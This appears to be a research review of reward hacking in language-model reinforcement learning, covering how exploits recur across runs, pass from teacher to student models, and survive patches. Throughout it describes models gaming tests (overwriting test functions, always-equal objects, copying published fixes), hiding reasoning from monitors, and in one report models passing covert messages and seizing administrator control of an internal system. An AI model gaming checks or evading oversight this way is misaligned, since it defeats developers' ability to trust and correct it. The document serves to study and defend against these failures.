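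Liu and colleagues also tried changing the training instead of the rules. In three of the simulations, after every third step, they discarded what the model had learned, which is similar to repeatedly returning to an early checkpoint. The model still found 67% of the historical loopholes on average, compared with 70% without the resets. With a KL penalty, it found between 67% and 73%. Neither measure did much to stop the model from discovering loopholes, as one would expect of fixes that leave the reward unchanged. These percentages count every loophole found at any point, so they do not show whether either measure made the exploits less common.

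Most of the training runs lasted ten steps. The researchers extended five of them to 100:

| Rules simulated | Loopholes found | Rules added | Step with the highest score | Historical loopholes rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

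Across the five runs, the model found 219 loopholes and the researchers added 198 rules. The rules had some effect, as all five runs reached their highest score by step 50, and in four of them the pass rate was zero at the last step. But the model found new loopholes throughout, as well as rewording old schemes.

In the drug-patent run, blocking one plan was not enough. An early rule limited how often a company could delay a cheaper rival by suing it. The next rules limited deals in which a company pays rivals to stay out of the market, and later ones covered minor changes to a drug that extend its protection. Each rule blocked one way of delaying competition, but delay presumably still raised the company's score. A mechanism patch would have had to remove that benefit.

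In SocioHack, the model could read each new rule before writing its next plan, which made rewording easier. A model that trains on hidden tests can learn about a patch only from changes in its reward, so surface patches may last longer there.

### What one attack misses

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides some evidence of how many exploits engineers are likely to miss when they look in only one run. Rajan repeated the same attack three times on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software bugs. Each time, Rajan prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5, with no further training, to write repairs that passed the tests without solving the problem.

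The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the correct repair, which it was not allowed to copy. A task counted as hackable only if a repair that passed the tests behaved differently from the correct one when Rajan ran both on the same inputs. This check matters because attackers sometimes solve the task by accident. When the attacker could not see the correct repair, 31% of its successful "exploits" were that repair.

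The three attacks found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. Together they found 35, of which 29 appeared in at least two attacks. That leaves 6 tasks that appeared in only one. The three totals add up to 85, so the other 29 tasks account for 79 appearances. Two appearances each would make 58, and the remaining 21 must come from tasks that appeared a third time. The attacks therefore overlapped as follows:

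| Number of attacks that found the task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Three | 21 |
| Two | 8 |
| One | 6 |

Each attack missed 6 or 7 of the 35 tasks. When one attack found a task hackable, another did too 84% of the time, compared with 23% when the first attack missed it. The same weaknesses recur, as they did across seeds in the training experiments, but not reliably enough for one attack to find them all.

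Even three attacks may have missed some. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest several times and want to know how many species they have not seen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed applying their methods to software testing, on the principle that rarely seen species indicate how many are still unseen. One such method is the Chao2 estimator, which Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues (2020), in *Inventory statistics meet big data*, give as:

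estimated total = S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

Here S is the number of species found, T is the number of surveys, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of species that appeared in exactly one and exactly two surveys. If each attack is a survey and each hackable task a species, the estimate is:

35 + (2/3) × 6²/(2 × 8) = 36.5

This suggests that the attacks missed one or two hackable tasks, but the true number is probably higher. *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* describes the estimate of missing species as a lower bound. The formula works best if every hackable task is equally easy to find. In that case, 6 tasks found once and 8 found twice would imply only about 4 found by all three attacks. The actual number was 21, so some tasks are much easier to hack than others, and the attacks may have missed more of the harder ones.

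Mistakes can instead push the estimate too high. Rajan's method would count a valid repair as an exploit if it behaved differently from the official one. In Khalighifar and colleagues' simulated surveys of 100 real species, a few very rare identification errors eventually pushed the estimate above 100. There are so few tasks here that if two of the six found only once were mistakes, the estimate would fall from 36.5 to 33.7.

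The estimate also applies only to this attacker. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found 11 hackable tasks among the same 49, and a stronger one might find more than 37. The estimate also doesn't count exploits. Three attacks that succeed on the same task may use three different exploits, so a patch based on one attack could fail even on the 21 tasks where all three succeeded.

### Repairs that do not work

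Rajan also tested whether language models can repair these tasks by writing extra tests. A new test should at least accept the correct solution, but 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected it. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one contradicted the software's documentation. In training, tests like these would withhold reward from honest solutions.

Another language model then judged whether the new tests blocked the exploits. In the first version of this process, it classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests on both the correct solution and the exploits, only 1 of the 7 repairs worked. Three other versions each repaired one or two tasks, but they mostly targeted the wrong exploits because of a file mix-up, so their results are not a fair measure of the method.

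Across all four versions, the judge decided 92 times that a test blocked an exploit. Rajan could check 61 of these decisions by running the code, and only 31 were right. The sample of tasks is small, but the result shows how engineers could believe they had fixed an exploit everywhere when the patch did not work even on the task that prompted it.

Checking patches by running them gave much better results. Rajan later accepted a new test only if the correct solution passed it and the exploit failed it. This later work included the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, whose maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled. For all 23, Rajan obtained a test that met both conditions.

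A test can meet both conditions and still be a surface patch. One exploit was a table of answers to the tests' 16 inputs. Adding a seventeenth input would defeat this table, but not one with 17 entries. Tests that generate new inputs each time would come closer to closing the loophole, because a fixed table could not cover them. Engineers can tell these repairs apart only by attacking again after the patch, preferably several times.

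### What decides whether a fix reaches other runs

Suppose ten runs train on the same set of tasks, and engineers patch the tests after finding an exploit in one run. If the patch changes code that all the tasks share, such as the KernelBench timer, it applies to every task in all ten runs, including tasks where nobody has noticed the exploit. If it changes only one task's own tests, it still reaches all ten runs, but only on that task, so a run that learned the exploit on a different task would keep earning reward for it there.

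The patch must also close the mechanism, which many of the SocioHack rules did not. The two conditions combine as follows:

| | Patch blocks the observed form | Patch closes the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks share the test code | This form stops paying on every task, but others may still pay | The exploit stops paying on every task, in any form |
| Each task has its own tests | This form stops paying on one task | The exploit stops paying on one task, in any form |

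The run_tests() loophole belongs in the top row because one scoring program checks every problem. A mechanism patch would stop the exploit from earning reward in all ten runs, whichever variant each run has learned. Most of the Terminal Bench exploits that depend on weak tests belong in the bottom row, where engineers would have to find and repair each hackable task separately.

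## What passes between models, and what remains after a fix

Several runs may share an exploit because each discovered it separately, because they inherited it from the same starting model, or because they learned it from another model's outputs. Inheriting it resembles standing variation in a population, and learning it from outputs resembles migrants bringing in a mutation. Repairing only the shared test code leaves the starting model and those outputs unchanged, so either can supply the exploit again wherever another reward has a similar flaw.

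### Exploits in the starting model

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views in earlier research: that exploits come from the starting model and training does little to spread them, and that training amplifies even very rare exploits. Both are partly right for the run_tests() loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B occasionally overwrote the tests, and training made this its usual behaviour. Ten runs from that model all start with the same rare behaviour, so they don't discover the exploit independently.

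Developers can no longer assume that a starting model is free of exploits learned in earlier training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used only models from late 2024, because major developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of preparing a model, and newer models could have already learned exploits at that stage. The Qwen3 models in most of the repeated-run experiments are more recent, so their earlier training may explain some of the agreement between runs.

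Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of the starting model directly by planting empty answers in about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples. On hard problems with the most easily fooled judge, all three reinforcement-learning runs that started this way developed an exploit, while none of the three matching runs without planted answers did. If the planted answers made no difference, this split would happen by chance one time in 20.

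The amount of planted material seemed to matter too. In the main part of the experiment, patterns took hold in none of 112 cases when they made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, in 2 of 112 at 1.2%, and in 7 of 112 at 4%. These cases include easy problems and a judge that the patterns almost never fooled, so the chance in a vulnerable run is higher. A trend this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

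### Cheating in worked examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate worked examples, frequently from a stronger model. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers to their arithmetic puzzles from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. When o4-mini could not solve a puzzle, it sometimes rewrote the test instead. Those answers also passed, and they made up about 1.2% of the examples kept, or roughly 190.

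The team first trained eight models by reinforcement learning without these examples, and only two learned to exploit the tests. They then fine-tuned the other six on the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the tests in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

Fine-tuning alone had left the exploit rate close to zero in every model, so developers who tested the models at that point would have found little wrong. In most of the models, however, the exploit began to spread within the next 100 steps. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it also used o4-mini's method of rewriting the test file. Several runs from one contaminated model may therefore share both a loophole and the way of exploiting it, which would make a surface patch more effective.

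No single share of bad examples causes this. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up exploiting the tests about 80% of the time at all three levels, but it got there sooner with a larger share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45% to 52% with the two larger shares.

Llama-3.2-3B is also one of the two models that stayed below 20% in the first experiment, with about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples. In the second, 100 cheats among 2,000 examples brought it to 80%. The proportion of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for this model.

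Khalifa and colleagues also removed every cheat from the examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, more than under any other countermeasure they tried. But the loophole was still open, and one of the first eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, had found a way to exploit it without any examples.

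Real training data contains similar material. SWE-agent-LM-32B is an open coding model whose developers fine-tuned it on 5,016 worked repairs of software bugs, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 of these that differed from the official repair by running both on the same inputs and having a language model review the differences. The reviewing model judged 60 of them (6.9%) wrong. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked 32 others as wrong. No person reviewed any of them. In another public training set, the first reviewing model judged 26 of 485 repairs wrong.

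Some of the wrong repairs were clearly exploits. One made an exception for the exact path that the test checked, and another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Others could be mistakes, such as a program that loaded only 400 of its 589 components, so the 6.9% is not directly comparable to the 1.2% in the puzzle experiment. Rajan did not train a model on the data to see whether the wrong repairs led to exploits. But any developer who fine-tunes on one of these sets passes its errors on to every later run.

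### From teacher to student

The puzzle experiment passed on a cheat that o4-mini used only occasionally. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research instead used teachers that had learned exploits through reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they describe four "vulnerability games":

- The model receives harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and can learn to behave safely only when the style resembles a test.
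- The model grades its own answers and is rarely audited, so it can claim that every answer is correct.
- A program scores summaries by how many words they share with a reference, which rewards copying.
- The model submits code in a file that also contains its score, which it can change.

When the team fine-tuned student models on a teacher's outputs, the students also cheated more. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* quotes Chen comparing this to "bad genes" that pass to future generations. The comparison is limited because, in several cases, an exploit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from a student that had copied it, so a model fix that works on a student may fail on its teacher.

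Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that filtering out every answer that cheats may not be enough to prevent this. They used a chess environment in which the model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. To make a teacher, they added a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B, and tuned the vector until the model attempted to hack nearly every game. They then had the teacher continue 100,000 lists of numbers and trained three copies of the original model on its answers, which contained nothing about chess or cheating.

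The three students attempted to hack in 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of teachers steered at random, hacked in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number lists did not cause the increase by itself. With 64 games per student, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

At each position, the students imitated the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), so they learned from more than the numbers themselves. Students that see only the finished text usually learn less from the teacher. The teacher cheated because it was steered, so the experiment does not show whether an exploit learned through reinforcement learning would pass on as easily.

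This kind of transfer appears to require that teacher and student start from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a teacher trained to count letters, but not in chess. After training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, though it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly. Earlier research by Cloud and colleagues found the same limit when a teacher passed on a preference for owls.

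Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns the steering vector that would produce the teacher's behaviour. This would explain the limit, because a vector that encourages cheating in one model would represent something different in an unrelated model. The explanation is probably incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a single vector reproduced only part of what their students had learned about counting letters.

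The requirement may also explain why filtering worked so well for Khalifa and colleagues. Their teacher came from OpenAI and their student was a Qwen model, so hidden transfer was unlikely. Runs that differ only in seed share a base model, so a developer who distils one into another needs a teacher that does not exploit the reward, as well as answers that contain no exploits. Repairing the teacher afterwards does not help, because the student still learns from answers the unrepaired teacher wrote.

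### From one exploit to others

A model may pass on a specific trick or a broader tendency to exploit rewards. In the vulnerability games, learning one exploit sometimes made a model more likely to use another or quicker to discover it. IBM Research describes the exploits as general skills, but the paper calls the transfer "structured but limited". The paper's description is safer to plan around because it implies that a fix aimed at one exploit would help against some of the others but not all.

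Other experiments also found partial transfer. After Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the contaminated examples and then on the puzzles, the share of its passing HumanEval answers that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning. Penalizing detected cheating on the puzzles reduced the Qwen2.5 share from 38% to 15%. The penalty thus reduced cheating on HumanEval, where it did not apply, but the model still cheated there about five times as often as before training.

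Liu and colleagues found that training on loopholes in real regulations helped a model find loopholes in invented ones. At its best checkpoint, the share it found was over 15 percentage points higher than that of models trained on the invented regulations. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards exaggerates the difference, but the model had learned more than the specific loopholes it trained on.

How far the tendency spreads depends on the model. In EleutherAI's tests on exploit types absent from the fine-tuning examples, GPT-OSS 20B cheated far more often than Qwen3 32B without being asked. But when the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, each found about 35%, so they were about equally able to find the new ones. A patch that covered only the exploit types in the examples would probably leave much more exploitation in GPT-OSS than in Qwen.

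In a later experiment, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and tracked its exploit rate on a separate set of exploit types. The rate rose from about 0.03% to 61%. This would be strong evidence of a general tendency to exploit, but the write-up is inconsistent about which set of problems the model trained on. Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so neither can show how quickly the tendency would spread under reinforcement learning.

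### Closing a loophole partway through training

If a model has already learned an exploit, closing the loophole should reduce its use, but might not erase what the model learned. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. Their flawed tests allowed three exploits. The model could return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, end the program before the tests could fail, or add a settings file that changes how the tests run. The model took 164 steps to reach the point where it consistently exploited the tests in at least a quarter of its answers.

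At about step 180, when the exploit rate was 40%, the team copied the model and continued training each copy with different tests. They did not tell the model that anything had changed.

| Tests after step 180 | Share of answers that exploited them |
|---|---|
| Only the false-equality exploit still works | 61% after 60 steps |
| Only the settings-file exploit still works | 54% after 60 steps |
| Only the early-exit exploit still works | 49% after 60 steps |
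| Complete tests that none of the exploits can pass | 6% within 20 steps, then 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the flawed tests again | Back to 25% within 22 steps |

After two of the three loopholes were closed, the model switched to the remaining exploit in all three cases and soon cheated more often than before the repair. This is a harder test of a partial repair than the one by Lyu and colleagues, who blocked a pattern from the first step, but the outcome was similar. In the two runs where they blocked the originally dominant pattern, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had.

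The model recovered quickly under the complete tests, perhaps partly because Beigi and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed. An honest attempt that failed some tests could still score higher than a failed exploit, so fewer groups of attempts would have had equal rewards, which give GRPO nothing to learn from. Recovery might take much longer with pass-or-fail rewards.

When the flawed tests returned, the exploit came back more than seven times as fast as it had first appeared. This was partly because the model was still exploiting the tests in 3% of its answers, presumably far more often than at the start of training. It had also kept its ability to recognise exploits. At each stage, the team showed it a fixed set of cheating answers and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. It gave strong answers to all three questions about 73% of the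 time, and training with the complete tests barely changed this.

Scores on these questions also helped predict which models would soon exploit the tests. Among checkpoints that exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of answers, those that did well on the questions reached an average of 37% within 20 steps, compared with 5% for those that did poorly. Suppose engineers repair the tests when the first of ten runs reaches onset. Some of the other nine may show little sign of the exploit but be close to using it. The repair would stop the exploit from earning reward, but if these models later train on similarly flawed tests, they may learn it sooner than a new run would.

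Beigi and colleagues' experiment shows what a repair does to a model that has already learned the exploit, and how easily later training can bring the exploit back. Because all their copies came from one checkpoint, it does not show how the response would differ between runs that learned the exploit independently.

### Checking a repaired model

Fixing one model cannot change the other nine runs, but it affects any models later derived from the repaired one. The repaired run matters most if developers use it to start new runs or to produce training data, because both can pass on whatever the fix did not remove.

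It is difficult to tell how often a repaired model still uses the exploit. If engineers test it on 1,000 problems and see no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of producing none. At that rate, a new run from the model with 256 rollouts per step would sample the exploit about three times every four steps. If the loophole is still open, or opens again in another environment, the run would have enough samples to reinforce the exploit.

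Searching the model's written reasoning for signs of cheating may not help while the exploit is rare. In EleutherAI's later experiment, the reasoning for 35 of 56 exploits (about 63%) from one early checkpoint did not mention cheating, bypassing or similar ideas. By a later checkpoint, that share had fallen to about 17%. The early exploits looked accidental, as if the model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that fooled the tests.

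A better check would be to do deliberately what Beigi and colleagues did. Engineers could train a disposable copy of the repaired model on the flawed reward and compare how quickly the exploit returns with how quickly it appears in the starting model. If it returns much sooner, the fix has suppressed the exploit without restoring the model to its earlier state. Engineers would then do better to start new runs from a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared.

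## What developers report from large training runs

Companies that train commercial models find and fix exploits in far more varied environments than researchers use in experiments. The companies usually report whether they changed the reward or the model, sometimes whether the exploit returned, and rarely whether anyone checked other runs for it.

### Early reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, reports that by late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had both described coding models that learned during training to write expected test values into their code or to bypass the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces model reasoning that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI recorded during training and published in 2025. One passage includes a plan to "circumvent verify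 to always return true", which is much like overwriting run_tests().

A second model can monitor this reasoning and catch such plans. But if developers build the monitor into the reward, models can learn to hide their reasoning and keep cheating, according to Rogero. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the non-profit evaluator METR therefore suggested using the monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring code instead of punishing the model.

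According to Rogero, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that had learned to exploit rewards also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this behavior in casual chats but not in more complex tasks. The developers had more success when they told the model during training that exploiting the reward was allowed, so that it would not learn to cheat against instructions. This approach limits the harm from learning an exploit but, like other model fixes, leaves the loophole open.

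### Copying a published fix

The exploit that developers describe in most detail occurs in tasks built from old software bugs. The model receives a project as it was before programmers fixed a bug, and has to fix the bug itself. Because the real fix already exists, the model can pass the tests by finding and copying it.

SWE-bench supplies each task as an image, a ready-made copy of the software environment. The official images still contained changes that programmers made after the bug report, including the fix, and a command that lists the project's full history could reveal them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a Qwen3-32B model that used such commands during reinforcement learning. Xiaomi applied SWE-bench's repair to its training images, checked its model repeatedly, and reported no reward hacking.

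The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar repair by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team removed each project's links to its online copy, along with labels that could lead to later changes. As training continued, however, the model reconnected projects to the code-hosting site GitHub or downloaded their history by other means. The team kept network access because honest solutions may need to install packages or read documentation, but it blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the model why. After inspecting rollouts by hand, the team reported that the exploit had effectively disappeared.

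Two companies applied much the same patch to their own runs, but only one reported new routes to the answer. The Qwen team links those routes to its model's growing ability. Differences in network access or in how each company checked for exploits could also explain why only one reported them. Xiaomi measured the exploit in its Qwen3-32B experiment by counting keywords from known commands, which could miss a new route.

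Xiaomi's next report, *MiMo-V2.6*, lists several more routes. In one rollout, the model had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. It installed a newer release of pytest and read the corrected code there. That command contains no link to the project, so a rule like the Qwen team's would have allowed it. The models in *Maco-RL* also found copies of the answer already on the machine:

| Route to the existing fix | Reports that describe it | What would close it |
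|---|---|---|
| Later changes left in the project's history | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, *Maco-RL* | Deleting those changes |
| Downloading current code from GitHub | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, *MiMo-V2.6* | Blocking access to the project's online copies |
| Installing a newer release | *MiMo-V2.6* | Blocking newer releases |
| Copies in caches and build files | *Maco-RL*, *MiMo-V2.6* | Finding and deleting every copy |

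These are four variants of one exploit. Engineers who saw only one in a run could easily leave the other three available. Cutting off network access would block the second and third, but not the first or last.

The CodeWorld tasks in *Maco-RL* ask a model to add whole features to existing software. In one early run, the model copied existing code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned reward. Copying probably spread partly because the tasks are so hard that few honest attempts succeeded. In an initial screening, a model failed all eight attempts on about 83% of the tasks.

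The team then removed the leaks it had identified, which should help every later run on those tasks. But the 12.33% comes from a single run before that fix, so it doesn't measure how much copying remained in later runs.

Xiaomi tried to find the remaining exploits before training. It deleted leaked answers and isolated the environments from the network. After each round of repairs, an attacking agent searched the environments again, often finding more weaknesses, until it could no longer exploit any environment. During training, a grading model looked for copied answers, and confirmed cases received no reward.

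Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both the Flash and Pro versions of Xiaomi's model. These figures are unusual because they cover more than one run. But Xiaomi combined changes to the environments, the reward and the model's earlier training, so we can't tell how much each contributed. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, 2% could mean up to about 500 confirmed exploits per step. Those earned no reward, but any exploits the grader missed could have earned reward and would not be counted in the 2%.

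The Qwen team concludes more broadly in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward function stays effective as models become more capable. Its experience with GitHub supports this, since a fix that worked early in training failed later in the same run. A developer who tests a fix on an early checkpoint may therefore overestimate how well it will work in a run that is further along.

### Repairs to a shared stock of environments

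Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a decision that affected one run. The document reporting this also describes repairs that reached many runs. In spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Deng and colleagues cite the document as evidence that exploits had begun to outpace developers' ability to filter or fix them. Anthropic does report this, but it refers to "reward hacks and misconfigurations" together and explains that a person had to judge each environment its tools flagged. The passage is therefore evidence of a review backlog and doesn't show that exploits returned after repair.

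In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a new review before another training run could use it. When many runs share environments, fixing a problem found in one run can protect the others. The process still missed some cases because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

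Anthropic also trained a new model on 80 unrepaired environments that models had exploited in at least one real run or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) reports that the model exploited rewards at a high rate. In simulations, it then carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. Flaws found in earlier runs or reviews could therefore still cause widespread exploitation in a new run. We don't know whether the new model used the same exploits as the earlier models, or whether it inherited any tendency to use them.

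Rogero describes a presentation by OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton about models that exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months. The models first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July 2026. It removed the models' access, patched the flaws they had used, and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

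The patch changed the environment but not the models' weights. This resembles the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, in which a model that had learned several exploits switched to the one that still worked. In February, Anthropic avoided the risk of such a switch by changing the environments and returning to an earlier checkpoint. With one case from each company, we can't tell whether returning to a checkpoint caused the difference in results.

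### Similar exploits in models from different developers

Tests of finished models offer indirect evidence about training. A model receives no reward for its score in an outside evaluation, so METR treats cheating there as a sign of what the model learned during training.

In METR's 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 once returned an object that compared as equal to any answer. Beigi and colleagues later studied this exploit and two others in a Qwen model. On another task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Instead, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, and prevented the program from measuring the real running time. METR saw similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

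CAISI compared several models on the same tasks in November 2025. On its version of CVE-Bench, a set of cybersecurity problems, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic exploited some of the same loopholes. One problem asked the model to crash a server through a particular software flaw, but GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman report for CAISI that at least 4.8% of attempts on these tasks succeeded through cheating.

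When models from different companies use the same exploit, this suggests that it is caused by a flaw in the task, since the models have different weights. Fixing the task should then help with all of them. But some exploits appeared in only one model. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, CAISI found five that o4-mini had passed with code tailored to the tests. It found no such cases for the other four models.

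All five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, also edited the test files on at least one task. The scoring system restores these files before running them, so the edits never worked, but this protection did not stop the trained models from attempting them.

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how often models tried to break the rules of its cybersecurity tests. All of them did, at rates from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the kinds of cheating varied widely between models, and that the rates depended substantially on how developers had trained them. A patch based on one company's model might therefore miss the ways another company's model cheats.

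In 2025, METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one group of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the scoring code. The British figures use different tasks and definitions, so we can't compare the two sets or use them to tell whether cheating has become more common since 2025.

Some models also still copy published fixes. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by the coding company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

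### What the reports leave out

Developers choose what to publish, and they can also limit what outsiders publish. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model on the same setup. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

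Most reports also omit the number of runs, which makes a clean run after a repair hard to interpret. In the easier version of the run_tests() experiment, four of ten runs never learned the exploit, even without a repair. If a developer with that setup patched the scoring program and saw no exploit in the next run, there was a 40% chance of that result anyway. Four clean runs in a row would be much better evidence, since that would happen less than 3% of the time without a repair.

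A falling rate of detected exploits can mislead too. METR warns that if future models show far fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule this out.

It is also hard to tell whether models found an exploit separately. In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT had a habit of mentioning goblins. According to Rogero, OpenAI traced this to a reward for a "nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI used outputs from models trained on that reward to fine-tune new models, which picked up the habit. Counting each affected version as a separate case would have meant counting the same origin several times.

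Developers also combine models within a single project. The Qwen team trained several specialists from one initial model and distilled them into Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team's rule against copying applied to the software-engineering specialist, but an exploit in any specialist could have reached the final model. Measuring how often the starting model used an exploit before each run would help developers distinguish inherited exploits from those discovered during training. They would also need to publish those rates and the number of runs.
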